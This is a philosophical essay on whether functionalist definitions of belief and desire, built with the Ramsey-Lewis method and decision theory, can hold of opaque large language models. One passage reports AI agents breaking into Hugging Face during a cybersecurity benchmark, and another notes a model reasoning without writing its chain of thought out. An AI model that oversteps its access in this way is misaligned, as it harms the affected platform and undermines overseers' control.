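# Whether functional definitions of belief and desire can be true of opaque artificial systems

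## Beliefs, desires and systems whose workings cannot be read

Functionalism is the view that what makes something a particular kind of mental state is what it does. A belief, for a functionalist, is a state that perception and reasoning produce in certain ways and that combines with desires to bring about action. On this view, what the state is made of makes no difference, so things without brains could have beliefs. Philosophers have treated computers as possible cases since the middle of the twentieth century. The most important cases today are large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These programs acquired their abilities through training on enormous amounts of text, and nobody wrote beliefs or goals into them line by line. Nor can anyone yet look at the numbers inside one and read off reasons for its answers. It is unclear whether a functional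 definition of belief and desire can be true of such a system, or how one would find out.

### Explaining action by belief and desire

A woman leaves home under a clear sky carrying an umbrella. A neighbour who sees her will probably suppose she believes that it will rain and wants to stay dry. Philosophers call states like these propositional attitudes, a term that goes back to Bertrand Russell. Each is an attitude, such as believing or wanting, towards a proposition, which is something that can be true or false. The proposition is the attitude's content, and in English it usually follows the word "that".

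People can take different attitudes to the same proposition. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) gives the example that someone may believe that it is hot outside, want it to be hot outside, or give it a probability of 0.5. The last of these is a credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1. The corresponding number for desire is a utility, though utilities have no obvious absolute scale and are meaningful only relative to one another. Attitudes can also be dormant, as when a sleeping person still believes that Paris is the capital of France.

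An explanation of what someone did must include both a content and an attitude towards it, such as belief or desire. Chalmers points out that if the concepts of killing and of humans are both active in an AI system, the system may be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even knowing the whole proposition is not enough, because a system that represents members of some group as often being refused loans may be recording a fact about lending, or it may have their refusal as a goal.

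Investigators already talk about AI systems in these terms. In July 2026, AI agents (language models connected to tools and set to work on a task) from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while working on a cybersecurity benchmark. The evaluation organisation METR then urged companies to identify the "motives" behind such incidents (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*). At Anthropic, which makes Claude, Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that inquiries into misbehaviour often depend on what a model was "thinking" at the time. Both METR and Lindsey put the mental word in quotation marks, which is prudent but leaves open whether the word states a fact about the system or is only a handy figure of speech.

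### Why behaviour alone does not define a belief

One way to settle the matter would be to define beliefs and desires by outward behaviour, as philosophical behaviourists such as Gilbert Ryle tried to do in the mid-twentieth century. For them, "Amelia is thirsty" meant roughly that Amelia would drink if someone offered her water. Such a definition would be convenient for machines whose workings nobody can read, since an observer could check whether a machine met it without looking inside.

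Translating beliefs and desires into dispositions to behave fails, and the computer scientist Doyle (1982), in *The Foundations of Psychology*, shows why with a programmer called Fred. Fred believes that his program has a bug. The obvious behavioural translation is that he is disposed to log in and debug it. But he will not log in if he believes that the computer is down, and he will dawdle if he wants to stretch the job out and earn more. The translation is plausible only if it includes these exceptions, and each exception mentions another belief or desire. Translating those into behaviour does not help, because what Fred does when he believes that the computer is down also depends on what he wants. He might telephone the operator, or he might go home.

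Other cases show the same gap between mental states and behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives the example of Gene, who believes that it will rain but leaves his umbrella at home because he enjoys singing in the rain. Conversely, skilled actors can show all the behaviour of pain without being in pain. Even laboratory behaviourists relied on the mental states they had officially given up. They kept their rats below normal body weight, which let them assume that the animals were hungry and wanted the food on offer.

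If Fred spends the afternoon idle, he may have noticed no bug, he may think the machine is down, or he may be padding his wages. Further observation can narrow these possibilities only with assumptions about his other attitudes. Anyone who can observe only a machine's output faces the same problem.

Functionalists kept the tie between mind and behaviour but stopped trying to define mental states one at a time. On their account, the belief that it will rain is a state that leads a system to take an umbrella if it also wants to stay dry. The belief and the desire each appear in the other's definition. This is not circular, because the definition introduces all the states at once, by their relations to inputs, outputs and one another, much as a set of equations fixes several unknowns together. On this account, Fred debugs slowly because he wants to earn a living without toil and believes that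 slow debugging is a way to do so. The account does not require Fred to have a brain, although Doyle adds that the definition may mention only what lies inside the system. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) likewise recommends reserving "belief", "desire" and "intention" for carefully specified functional roles when describing AI, and denies that present language models have unified beliefs of the human sort.

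### From labelled goals to learned numbers

Programmers built the AI programs of Doyle's day by hand, so an investigator knew where to look for beliefs, desires and intentions. A belief was a statement in a database, a desire was a goal statement, and an intention was an item on an agenda. Some programs, which Doyle calls reason maintenance systems, also stored justifications. A justification was a rule that if the program's current state contained certain items and lacked certain others, it should also contain some further item. An investigator could look up the justification to find out why the program had adopted a goal. The labels were a good starting point, but they didn't prove that the program had beliefs or desires. By the functionalist's standard, the entries in a list headed "goals" are desires only if they function as desires, and the programmer could have given the list any name.

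Language models offer no such list. A language model is an artificial neural network, and *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes its parts. Simple units, called neurons, are arranged in layers, and each connection between them has a number called a weight. Each unit multiplies its inputs by the weights, adds them up, applies a fixed mathematical function and passes the result to the next layer. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network turns each token into a long list of numbers. A mechanism called attention then updates each list, layer by layer, with information from other tokens. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", attention can link "it" to "class".

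The last layer yields a probability for every possible next token. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) gives the example of "The cat sat on the", after which "mat" gets some probability, and so do "banana" and "aardvark". The software picks one token, usually a likely one, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. Picking the token is called sampling, and it usually involves chance, so the same question can get different answers. The text that the network can take into account at once is its context window.

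A neural network's weights stay the same from one conversation to the next. Its activations, the values that its units take while it processes a particular text, are temporary. Chalmers suggests that the weights would encode dormant attitudes and the activations would encode active ones. "The model" properly means the set of weights, and an instance is those weights running on one particular text. Thousands of instances may run at the same time on different texts.

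Training sets the network's weights. In pre-training, the network computes probabilities for the next token in existing text, often trillions of words, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. The resulting model continues text well but follows instructions poorly. Developers then train it on examples of suitable replies and with reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights towards outputs that score well with human raters or automatic checks. Many recent systems also learn to write out intermediate steps before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls these steps chains of thought and credits them with large gains in mathematics and coding.

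Millière and Buckner call it the redescription fallacy to infer that a language model only predicts tokens, and so cannot reason or believe, because pre-training, the first phase of its training, rewards only good prediction. This inference leaves out the later training, and it treats the objective that shaped a system as a full description of what the resulting system does. They are right, but their point is not evidence that models have beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein note that pre-training puts no direct pressure on a network to represent the world or the truth. If a network comes to do so, it does so as a means to better prediction. How a model was trained therefore doesn't settle whether it has beliefs, and one has to study the trained network.

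### No access, and access without a translation

People use "opacity" for two different obstacles to that study. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026), following the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, distinguishes models that are black boxes because their owners keep them secret from those that are too complex for anyone to follow. Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity and AI*, treats opacity as a relation between a person and a system, which is helpful because it allows a system to be opaque to a bank's customer but clear to the bank.

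Secrecy is the obstacle for most outside researchers. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) note that a company may place hidden instructions at the start of the text, filter the output, add web search, or use an undisclosed sampling method. An apparent preference in the answers might therefore belong to the model or to a filter. The product can also change without notice. On one test of distinguishing primes from other numbers, the performance of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 varied by up to 60% between their March and June 2023 versions, so an attitude that a researcher attributed to GPT-4 in March might not have fitted the June version. Publishing the weights removes much of this difficulty, because anyone with enough computing power can then run a fixed version without the company's additions and record every activation.

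The other obstacle remains after publication, and the companies face it too. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that his own staff see "vast matrices of billions of numbers" when they look inside a model. They have access to all of these numbers. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, told Axios for *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that making such a system is more like growing it than designing its behaviour. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) extends the point to training, arguing that designers can have full access to the learning process and still not understand how the network learns.

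A system is opaque in the relevant sense if nobody can translate its computation into reasons, even if every number in it can be inspected. Doyle borrows an example from the philosopher Hilary Putnam that shows why inspection is not enough. A square peg will not go into a round hole of equal area. A description of every particle in the peg and board would presumably account for this, at enormous length, but it would obscure the useful explanation, which is that the peg is square and the hole is round. A record of every multiplication in a language model is a causal account that is unhelpful in the same way. Müller observes that when people ask why a system made a decision, they want a justification in terms of reasons as well as a cause.

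Researchers disagree about how far the translation has got. According to Amodei, Anthropic found more than 30 million "features", combinations of neurons that correspond to recognisable concepts, in one mid-sized model, but he suspects that even a small model holds a billion concepts or more. In a blog post that was widely debated in 2026, Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire argued that networks may be more legible than most of his colleagues suppose. His example was a neuron in an old image-recognition network that responds to both cats and cars. It had looked like a hopeless mixture, but he traced it to a V shape that the two have in common. *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, also notes that Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the argument little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center put current understanding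 of the best models' inner workings at under 0.01%. Even if Cammarata is right, a V-shape detector supplies only a concept, not a belief, and Chalmers's examples show that explaining action requires much more than concepts.

Reading a system's chain of thought may not fully solve this problem. Chains of thought are in plain English and often read like a person's reasons, but they may leave out some of the reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much more capable than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the reasoning.

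### Three questions

Human brains are opaque in this sense too, and people explained one another by belief and desire for thousands of years before anyone recorded a neuron's activity. So opacity alone cannot show that a machine has no beliefs. What opacity does affect is clearer if we separate three questions that discussions of AI minds often conflate.

Whether a functional definition of belief and desire can be true of any computing system is a philosophical question. It concerns what the definition requires, whether a mechanism could meet those requirements, and whether a machine that met them would thereby have beliefs. Opacity hardly matters here, since a fully readable program would serve as an example.

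Whether the specification is true of a particular language model is a factual question about that model, and showing that machines in general can satisfy it does not settle the question. Goldstein and Levinstein find strong evidence that language models contain internal representations of the world, but inconclusive evidence on whether the models' dispositions to act are stable enough for beliefs and desires. There is also some doubt about whether to examine the model or an instance of it. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, inferred degrees of belief from models' answers and found that these shifted as an instance reasoned, so what is true of an instance is not necessarily true of the model it runs on.

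Opacity makes it hard to tell whether a functional definition of belief or desire is true of a system. Smolin and Wilder used some of a model's answers to predict others, which did not depend on identifying any state inside the network. The predictions were good for highly capable models and much poorer for weaker ones. If researchers look inside a network and find nothing that plays the role of a desire, the result is ambiguous. They may not yet have learned to read the network, in which case the definition may still be true of it, or the network may contain no such state, in which case the definition is false of it.

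## How a functional specification of belief and desire is written

Checking whether a functional definition of belief and desire is true of a system requires writing the definition out clause by clause. The standard method goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who showed in the 1920s how to restate a scientific theory without its special vocabulary. David Lewis later applied Ramsey's idea to the mind.

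### From a story to a definition

Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, introduces the method with a murder story. A detective tells the assembled household that X, Y and Z conspired to kill Mr Body. X was once Body's partner in the gold fields of Uganda, Y set a time bomb in the attic, and X gave Z a lead pipe in the billiard room. Nobody has heard these names before, and the detective never explains them, but by the end everyone understands them. X is whoever did the things the detective attributes to X. If Plum, Peacock and Mustard fit the story, and no other three people do, then X is Plum, Y is Peacock and Z is Mustard.

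Lewis holds that "belief", "desire" and "pain" are defined by their roles in a theory, as the detective's names are defined by their roles in his story. The theory is folk psychology, which is what people commonly know about how perception affects the mind, how mental states affect one another and how they lead to action.

To turn this story into definitions, we first collect its platitudes, such as that people who want to stay dry tend to shelter when they believe it is raining. We then join the platitudes into one long sentence, T[belief, desire, …]. The mental words in this sentence are the ones we need to define. Lewis calls all the other words O-terms, meaning old terms that we already understood. They include words for visible things, such as rain and limbs, as well as "because" and the language of mathematics.

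The next step is to replace every mental word with a variable, which gives T[x₁, x₂, …]. With gaps where the mental words stood, this is neither true nor false. Putting "there exist" in front makes it a complete claim again:

∃x₁ ∃x₂ … T[x₁, x₂, …]

This is the Ramsey sentence of the theory. It amounts to the claim that some states relate to the senses, to behaviour and to one another in the ways folk psychology describes, and it contains no mental words. A sequence of states that makes it true is a realisation of the theory. Each mental word is then defined by its place in that sequence, so belief is whatever comes first, desire is whatever comes second, and so on.

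Because the words are defined together, they succeed or fail to refer together. If nothing comes close to realising the theory, "belief" names nothing, like "the moon of Venus". If two different sets of states realise it equally well, "belief" is like "the moon of Mars", since Mars has two moons. Lewis at first thought that such a word would also name nothing, but in *Reduction of Mind* (1994) he was inclined to call it ambiguous. A theory that is true of people can be false of other things. Jackson and Pettit's *In defence of folk psychology* (1990) gives the example of the Taj Mahal, which has no beliefs or desires because it does not satisfy the theory.

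Lewis also came to think he had made collecting the principles of folk psychology sound too easy. People know folk psychology much as they know the grammar of their language. They can tell whether an explanation of someone's behaviour conforms to it, but they cannot state its principles. He therefore called his proposal a recipe for analyses. Nobody has followed the recipe to completion, so anyone who wants to test a machine has the method and some sample clauses but no finished specification.

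### A soda machine with two states

Doyle applies the method to a machine small enough to describe completely. It sells sodas for ten cents and takes nickels (five cents) and dimes (ten cents). It has two internal states, S0 and S5.

| State | Coin | What the machine does | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| S0 | nickel | nothing yet | S5 |
| S0 | dime | dispenses a soda | S0 |
| S5 | nickel | dispenses a soda | S0 |
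| S5 | dime | dispenses a soda and a nickel | S0 |

Here the four rows take the place of the platitudes. "S0" and "S5" are the new terms, and the words for coins and sodas are the old ones. Replacing the new terms with variables gives this Ramsey sentence: there are states x and y such that receiving a nickel in x leads to y; receiving a dime in x produces a soda and leaves the machine in x; receiving a nickel in y produces a soda and leads to x; and receiving a dime in y produces a soda and a nickel and leads to x. Doyle writes this as two sentences, one for each state, but each mentions the state the other introduces, so strictly a single "there are" has to govern both.

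To be in S5 is to be in the state y of such a pair. We would naturally describe S5 as the state of having five cents' credit, although the definition doesn't use the idea of credit. S5 might be the position of a cog or a charge on a chip. For minds, Lewis says that currents in silicon or a huge assemblage of jangling beer cans could in principle fill the roles. Which state fills a role in a given system is a scientific question.

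From the outside, a machine in S0 and a machine in S5 look the same until someone inserts another coin, and then the same nickel gets a soda from only one of them. (Doyle later replaces the sodas in the description with internal signals, since a machine with an empty rack can do its part and still dispense nothing.)

### Clauses for belief and desire

S5 causes the machine to dispense a soda when it gets a nickel, but it does not make dispensing one reasonable for the machine. Philosophers call the clauses for belief and desire, by contrast, rationalising, because they connect states in ways that show an action or a belief to be reasonable given the agent's other attitudes.

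A specification needs input clauses, which run from perception to belief; inference clauses, which run from attitudes to further attitudes; and output clauses, which run from attitudes to action. A simple input clause is that an agent facing something round, with its eyes open and in good light, typically comes to believe that something round is there. A simple inference clause is that an agent that believes p, and believes that q follows from p, tends to believe q. Doyle adds two more, which it will help to name:

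- The means clause: an agent that desires p, and believes that doing M would achieve p, comes to desire to do M, other things being equal.
- The choice clause: an agent that desires to do M, and believes M to be better than anything else it desires to do, does M.

The woman with the umbrella desires to stay dry and believes that carrying an umbrella would keep her dry. The means clause implies that she comes to desire to carry one, and the choice clause implies that she carries it if she thinks this is better than the other actions she is considering.

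There seems to be an obstacle to writing a Ramsey sentence for these clauses. People can believe indefinitely many things, and it would be hopeless to have a separate variable for the belief that it will rain, the belief that Paris is in France and all the others. Lewis's solution is to treat belief as one relation between people and propositions, just as temperature in centigrade is one relation between objects and numbers. Two variables are then enough for the four clauses. There are relations R₁ and R₂, between agents and propositions, such that:

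- an agent facing something round in good light typically comes to bear R₁ to the proposition that something round is there;
- an agent that bears R₁ to p, and to the proposition that q follows from p, tends to bear R₁ to q;
- an agent that bears R₂ to p, and R₁ to the proposition that doing M would achieve p, comes to bear R₂ to its doing M, other things being equal;
- an agent that bears R₂ to its doing M, and R₁ to the proposition that M is better than its other candidates, does M.

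Belief is R₁ and desire is R₂. The list doesn't label them, but they are not interchangeable. If we swapped them, the list would imply that people who see a round thing want there to be a round thing in front of them.

Doyle calls his own clauses "woefully simplistic" and thinks a serious specification would need a better theory of rationality. One obvious shortcoming is that the clauses treat belief and desire as all or nothing. Someone who thinks rain is possible but unlikely, and would rather not carry anything, has to weigh these considerations against each other, and the clauses do not cover how she does it.

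### Credence, utility and the umbrella

Decision theory fills this gap with numbers. It replaces belief with credence and desire with utility, and it has the agent choose the action with the highest expected utility:

EU(a) = Σ Cr(s) × U(a, s)

The sum runs over the possible states of the world, s. Cr(s) is the agent's credence that s is the actual state, and U(a, s) is the utility of doing a in s. This simple version assumes that the action doesn't affect which state is actual, just as taking an umbrella doesn't affect the weather.

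Suppose carrying the umbrella is worth 8 to the woman whatever the weather. Leaving it at home is worth 10 if the day is dry, because her hands are free, and 0 if it is wet. Her credence in rain is 0.3. Then carrying it has an expected utility of (0.3 × 8) + (0.7 × 8) = 8, and leaving it has (0.3 × 0) + (0.7 × 10) = 7, so she should carry it. If her credence in rain is c, leaving it has an expected utility of 10 × (1 − c). This equals 8 when c is 0.2, so she should carry the umbrella above that credence and leave it below.

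The switching point also depends on what she wants. If getting wet were worth 6 to her instead of 0, she would leave the umbrella at any credence in rain below 0.5. Someone who enjoys getting wet might never carry one. Doubling all the original utilities and adding 5 doesn't change her choice, because only the relative sizes of the differences between them matter. Carrying is then worth 21, leaving is worth 25 in the dry and 5 in the wet, and she still switches at a credence of 0.2.

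The input clause also has a numerical form, which decision theorists call conditionalisation. Suppose the woman, before she draws the curtains, has a credence of 0.15 in rain, 0.4 in a grey sky, and 0.12 in both. If she then sees that the sky is grey, her new credence in rain should be 0.12 divided by 0.4, which is 0.3. Before she looked, leaving the umbrella was worth 8.5, more than taking it. Now she takes it, and the specification shows how seeing the grey sky led to that change.

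*Radical Misinterpretation* (Elliott 2023) assembles the full version of this role from a dozen or so of Lewis's papers. Let P be an agent's credences and U its utilities. For any evidence e that the agent might receive, it should update its credences to P(· | e), meaning P conditionalised on e, keep U unchanged, and do whatever has the highest expected utility given P(· | e) and U. Because this covers evidence the agent may never receive, the specification is a claim about what a system would do as well as what it has done. Elliott's example is a man called Karl who is afraid of clowns. If the circus never comes to town, he will never run from a clown, but he is still afraid, because he would run if he met one. For a language model, the specification also covers its responses to texts that nobody has yet typed.

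Lewis preferred to assign the functional role to a whole system of beliefs and desires. He thought that this system must divide into smaller states somehow, but that folk psychology gives little guidance on how. A network could therefore satisfy such a specification without storing each belief in its own place. Failing to find a separate item for "Paris is the capital of France" would not show that the network lacked that belief.

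### Other things equal

Doyle's means clause would be false without the words "other things being equal". Many people want money and believe that robbing a bank would get them some, but have no desire to rob one. One objection is that the qualification makes the clause empty, because whenever an agent fails to desire the means to its ends, a defender can reply that other things must not have been equal.

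The complaint is fair against a single clause but much weaker against the whole specification, because most of the exceptions come from other beliefs and desires, which the specification also covers. The would-be robber, for example, believes that she might go to prison and wants not to. In the expected-utility version, prison is one of the outcomes in the sum, so no special exception is needed.

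Some exceptions come from outside the agent's psychology, as when someone faints or a noise distracts her. To allow for these, Lewis states the platitudes as tendencies. A person in a certain combination of states who receives a certain stimulus tends, with a certain probability, to go into certain other states and act in a certain way. Such a clause can be true if the tendency occasionally fails, but would be false if it failed most of the time. A system can therefore satisfy the specification even if its output is somewhat random, as it is when a language model uses sampling.

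### Near enough

Folk psychology probably contains mistakes, and so would any specification we wrote down. If one mistake made the Ramsey sentence false, nobody would have beliefs. Lewis deals with this by returning to the detective. Suppose the detective made only one mistake, which was to put Y's visit to the attic twenty minutes too early. Strictly, his story is then true of nobody, but Plum, Peacock and Mustard come very close, and we would still say he was talking about them. In the same way, "belief" and "desire" name the states that come nearest to filling the roles, as long as they come near enough and nothing else is equally near. Lewis builds some of this tolerance into the theory itself by requiring only most of the platitudes to be true.

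There is no exact line between states that fill the roles of belief and desire nearly enough and states that don't. Lewis compares "dephlogisticated air", an eighteenth-century chemist's term from a theory that turned out to be false. He thinks it is indeterminate whether the term referred to oxygen or to nothing. He is confident that people's states easily fill the roles nearly enough, and he mentions that very different states might also do so in artificial intelligences. It could well be indeterminate whether a particular machine has beliefs and desires.

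An individual can also be in a state that does not play its usual role in them. Someone with total paralysis, for example, can be in pain although the pain causes no movement. Lewis allows for this by defining a state's role by what is typical for a kind, such as the human species. Pain is the state that typically causes wincing and avoidance in humans, and the paralysed person is in that state.

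Typicality creates its own problem, which Elliott describes in a draft paper, *Of Mice and Madmen*. In a very large population, one person makes almost no difference to what is typical. We can define a contrived state that, in everyone except George, is the state that fills the role of pain in human beings. In George, it is whatever state he is in when he enjoys his lunch. Across eight billion people, the contrived state has practically the same typical causes and effects as the real one. If typicality is all that counts, the contrived state is an equally good candidate for pain, and George is in pain when he enjoys his lunch. Elliott concludes that the definition needs refining, perhaps by excluding such contrived states, but not that functionalism is wrong. For a machine, it is also unclear what its kind would be. The candidates include all instances of one model and all language models.

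A researcher looking for the states that fill the roles also has to choose the right level of description. Lewis imagines two mechanical calculators of the same design. Each stores the carried digit in one of two registers, depending on the position of a switch, and one machine is using register A while the other is using register B. The same kind of state plays the carrying role in both machines: the state of whichever register the switch selects. Similarly, if a neural network held the same belief in different units from one text to the next, a researcher who looked only at particular units might wrongly conclude that nothing stable filled the role.

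### How irrational a believer can be

The clauses make rationality part of the definition of belief, and Lewis accepts this. He argues that if beliefs are whatever plays a certain role in folk psychology, and folk psychology credits people with "a modicum of rationality", then anything that has beliefs must be at least modestly rational. Elliott complains that philosophers often take Lewis to require as much rationality as possible. Lewis required only that agents be more rational than not. He thought that Bayesian models, which combine conditionalisation with expected utility, describe an ideal that people approximate by taking shortcuts.

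Smithies, Lennon and Samuels (2022), in *Delusions and Madmen*, reject even the modest requirement. They do not rely on the familiar evidence that people reason badly. In Peter Wason's selection task, people see four cards showing A, B, 1 and 2, and have to test the rule that a card with an A on one side has a 1 on the other. Most fail to turn over the 2, although an A on its back would refute the rule. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people read a description of Linda, a former student activist, and judge it more probable that she is a feminist bank teller than that she is a bank teller, which is impossible. These results refute the view that believers are perfectly rational, but hardly anyone holds that view, and the same people reason well enough much of the time.

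Clinical delusions do not settle the matter either. Patients with Capgras delusion maintain that an impostor has replaced someone close to them, and patients with Cotard delusion maintain that they are dead, but their reasoning may still be partly intact. One Cotard patient visited South Africa and, believing he was dead, inferred from the heat that he must be in hell.

Smithies and colleagues argue instead from a gradual series of cases. Some Capgras patients show no concern for the missing spouse and live contentedly with the supposed impostor. It is still natural to say that these patients believe what they assert, and Smithies and colleagues think this is because the assertions express a feeling of conviction. They then imagine a patient whose feeling of conviction has no basis in evidence and no sensible effect on reasoning, action or speech, then someone all of whose beliefs are like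 this, and finally a whole species of such people. They argue that there is no principled point in the series at which to say that belief has stopped.

Lewis can accept a single madman, whose states don't play their normal roles, because those states do play them in other members of his kind, but Lewis cannot accept a whole species of such madmen. Smithies and colleagues take this to show that we do not understand "belief" only through a theory. We also know from our own case what it is like to feel convinced, and we can imagine that feeling without its usual causes and effects.

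The gradualness of the series does not establish much, since there is no sharp line between simmering and boiling, yet some water is definitely not boiling. Smithies and colleagues accept that a threshold for belief could be vague, but think it arbitrary to set one low enough to include every actual human being and high enough to exclude their imagined species. Lewis has a reason for putting it roughly there, which is that beyond that point attributing beliefs and desires stops helping to explain and predict what people do. Smithies and colleagues answer that prediction doesn't require rationality, since we can predict that an embarrassed man will blush, and blushing is not rational. That is true of embarrassment, but people believe countless different things, each of which affects what they do in its own way. Unlike a single rule about blushing, the rationalising clauses help with these,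 because they apply to any proposition.

Lewis's best reply concerns the content of the madman's supposed conviction. A belief has to be a belief that something is the case. Even if the man feels utterly certain, something must make this a conviction that his wife is an impostor rather than a conviction that it is Tuesday. It cannot be anything he would say, infer or do, because the example removes all of that. Smithies and colleagues suggest that the content may come from how the conviction feels, perhaps together with causal links to the surroundings, but they leave the theory for later work. Without one, it is not clear that they have described a belief rather than just a feeling of certainty. Lewis's modest requirement still stands, though a good theory of how feelings get their content could overturn it.

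The dispute affects what one should conclude about machines. If Lewis is right, a model whose answers and actions made no sense together would for that reason have no beliefs. If Smithies and colleagues are right, such a model could have beliefs as long as it felt conviction, and a perfectly coherent model that felt nothing might have none. Some philosophers object to clauses like Doyle's for a different reason, that rationality cannot be codified.

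### Whether the role fixes what an attitude is about

The reply to Smithies and colleagues assumes that a state's content depends at least partly on its role. Many philosophers, including Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske, have held that the role determines only whether a state is a belief, a desire or some other attitude. On their view, its content comes from something else, such as causal connections between the state and things in the world, or what evolution selected the state to do. This view is attractive partly because people can take almost any attitude to almost any proposition, which suggests that attitude and content are determined separately.

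Schwarz (2024), in *Mental content and functional role*, argues that a state's functional role constrains its content as well as the type of attitude it is. To a first approximation, a state with the role of a desire for coffee makes its owner do whatever she believes will get her coffee. If the role left the content open, some other factor could give this state the content that horses can fly. The state would not then be a desire for horses to fly, because it would only make its owner seek coffee. It would not be a desire for coffee either, because it would have the wrong content. Schwarz concludes that there is no such state, and that the best explanation is that role constrains content.

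Doyle's means clause applies only if the p that the agent desires is the same p that the agent believes the means M would achieve. A theory that assigned contents to beliefs and desires without regard to their roles could break this match, and would then leave unexplained why desires lead to actions that tend to satisfy them.

One can accept this and still object that it doesn't explain how a state inside a head can be about the weather. Papineau (1993), in *The Teleological Theory of Representation*, sets out the complaint that functionalism describes a structure of internal causes and treats "that it will rain" as merely a convenient label for a position in that structure. According to Elliott, Lewis did regard contents as labels in roughly this sense. We use numbers to keep track of temperatures because the relations between the numbers mirror the relations between the temperatures, and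 no one supposes that a warm room represents the number 25. We use propositions to keep track of mental states in the same way.

Papineau shows that including distant causes in the role does not supply what is missing. If a belief were about whatever typically causes it, the belief that there is an ice cream in front of you would be about the presence of a real ice cream, a plastic one or a hologram, since any of these can cause it, and it plainly isn't. On his account, a belief is instead about the condition that it has the biological purpose of accompanying, where purposes come from past selection, which can include an individual's own learning.

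A state's functional role narrows down its content but does not always fix it completely. Schwarz discusses an example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, in which Mary plays the cello at three in the morning to annoy her neighbour Fred. Someone with the same dispositions on a distant duplicate of Earth would be trying to annoy a duplicate of Fred, so the dispositions alone do not determine whom Mary has in mind. Stalnaker inferred that they determine nothing about content. Schwarz replies that on most hypotheses about what Mary believes and wants, playing the cello at that hour would make no sense, so her behaviour rules those hypotheses out.

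Each added clause can rule out more assignments of beliefs and desires. If we know only that the woman took an umbrella, she may expect rain and want to stay dry, or she may expect sunshine and want to carry an umbrella in the sun. Once we require that grey skies typically raise credence in rain, and find that grey skies are what make her take the umbrella, the sunshine hypothesis looks much worse. Lewis thought that some rival assignments would survive even a complete set of such clauses. To choose between them, he added presumptions about which attitudes are reasonable for someone with that person's history. For example, a craving for a saucer of mud for its own sake would be unintelligible in a human. It is much harder to know what to presume about a network whose whole history is its training.

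## Whether a machine that fits the specification thereby has beliefs

If a machine satisfied a completed version of Doyle's list of clauses, a functionalist would conclude that it had beliefs and desires, because on this view there is nothing more to having them. Some philosophers reject this conclusion on principle. Donald Davidson and John McDowell deny that any list of clauses could define belief. Ned Block describes a machine that gives all the right answers without thinking, and Hilary Putnam and John Searle argue that a specification is so easy to satisfy that even a rock or a wall satisfies it.

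### Whether rules can capture what is reasonable

When we work out what other people believe, we look for an interpretation that makes them mostly reasonable. If a friend seems to believe both that a shop is open and that it is closed, we suspect that we have misunderstood her before we credit her with a contradiction. Davidson argued in 1970 that nothing in physics corresponds to this constraint. In 1985 McDowell turned the point against functionalism, and in particular against Brian Loar, who had tried to write out the functional theory of belief in detail. The argument goes roughly as follows:

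1. To explain an action or belief by someone's attitudes is to show that it was, at least approximately, what she ought to have done or thought given those attitudes.
2. No finite set of rules captures what people ought to do or think.
3. A functional specification is a finite set of rules about what causes what.
4. So no functional specification captures what belief and desire are.

The idea behind step 1 is that there are two ways of making something intelligible. We explain shivering by pointing out how bodies generally react to cold. We explain why the woman took her umbrella by showing that it made sense given what she believed and wanted. McDowell thinks causal generalisations give only the first kind of explanation, even if they are all true.

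Step 2 is plausible because reasonable responses depend on many things. Someone whose colleague says the trains have stopped should usually believe him. She should not if he is a practical joker, unless he looks upset, and even then he may be acting. We can write a rule for each exception, but those rules will have exceptions too. McDowell adds that any rules we wrote would express only our current opinion of what is rational, which could be wrong.

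Loar and Lewis can accept step 2. Their clauses have to be true of believers, and believers only have to be roughly rational. Loar required little more than that they avoid plain contradictions and draw simple consequences, and Lewis's requirement was just as modest. There is good reason to think this is enough, since two people can disagree about whether it is rational to buy lottery tickets and still agree about what a particular buyer believes about the odds and wants to do with the money. If the concept of belief included the whole ideal of rationality, they should also disagree about what she believes.

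Reasons and causes are also less separate than the objection requires. In 1963 Davidson himself pointed out that people can have a reason for doing something and do it for a different reason. A cellist may want to annoy his neighbour, and know that playing at night would do so, but play only because he has a concert tomorrow. According to Davidson, the wish to annoy is not the reason he plays because it did not cause the playing. If Davidson is right, an explanation by reasons is also a causal explanation, and causal clauses state part of what must hold for such an explanation to be true.

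Even if the argument succeeded, it would show only that we cannot define belief by a list of rules, not that machines cannot have beliefs. A brain is a finite mechanism too, and it responds to reasons that nobody has codified. The lack of codified rules was a practical problem for programs like those of Doyle's day, because a programmer had to write the rules. Nobody writes such rules for a language model, which learns its habits of response from examples. McDowell's argument shows that any written specification will be a rough and incomplete guide to belief, but Lewis never expected more than that.

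### A machine that looks up its answers

Block's machine, which he described in 1981, has to hold a typed conversation for an hour. Only so much text fits into an hour, so the number of possible conversations is finite. Block imagines that programmers have written down all the sensible ones in advance. When a tester types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. When the tester replies, the machine finds a conversation that begins with all three lines so far and prints the fourth. It does nothing else. The argument is short:

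1. The machine responds as a thinking person would to anything the tester could type.
2. The machine has no beliefs, since all the good sense in its answers is that of the programmers who chose them.
3. So responding as a thinking person would is not enough for having beliefs.

Nobody could build such a machine. Suppose the tester has only 1,000 sensible remarks to choose from at each turn and speaks thirty times. The machine then needs a separate final answer for each of 1,000³⁰, or 10⁹⁰, possible sequences of remarks, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block replied that this doesn't matter, because a definition of belief has to give the right result for merely possible machines as well as actual ones.

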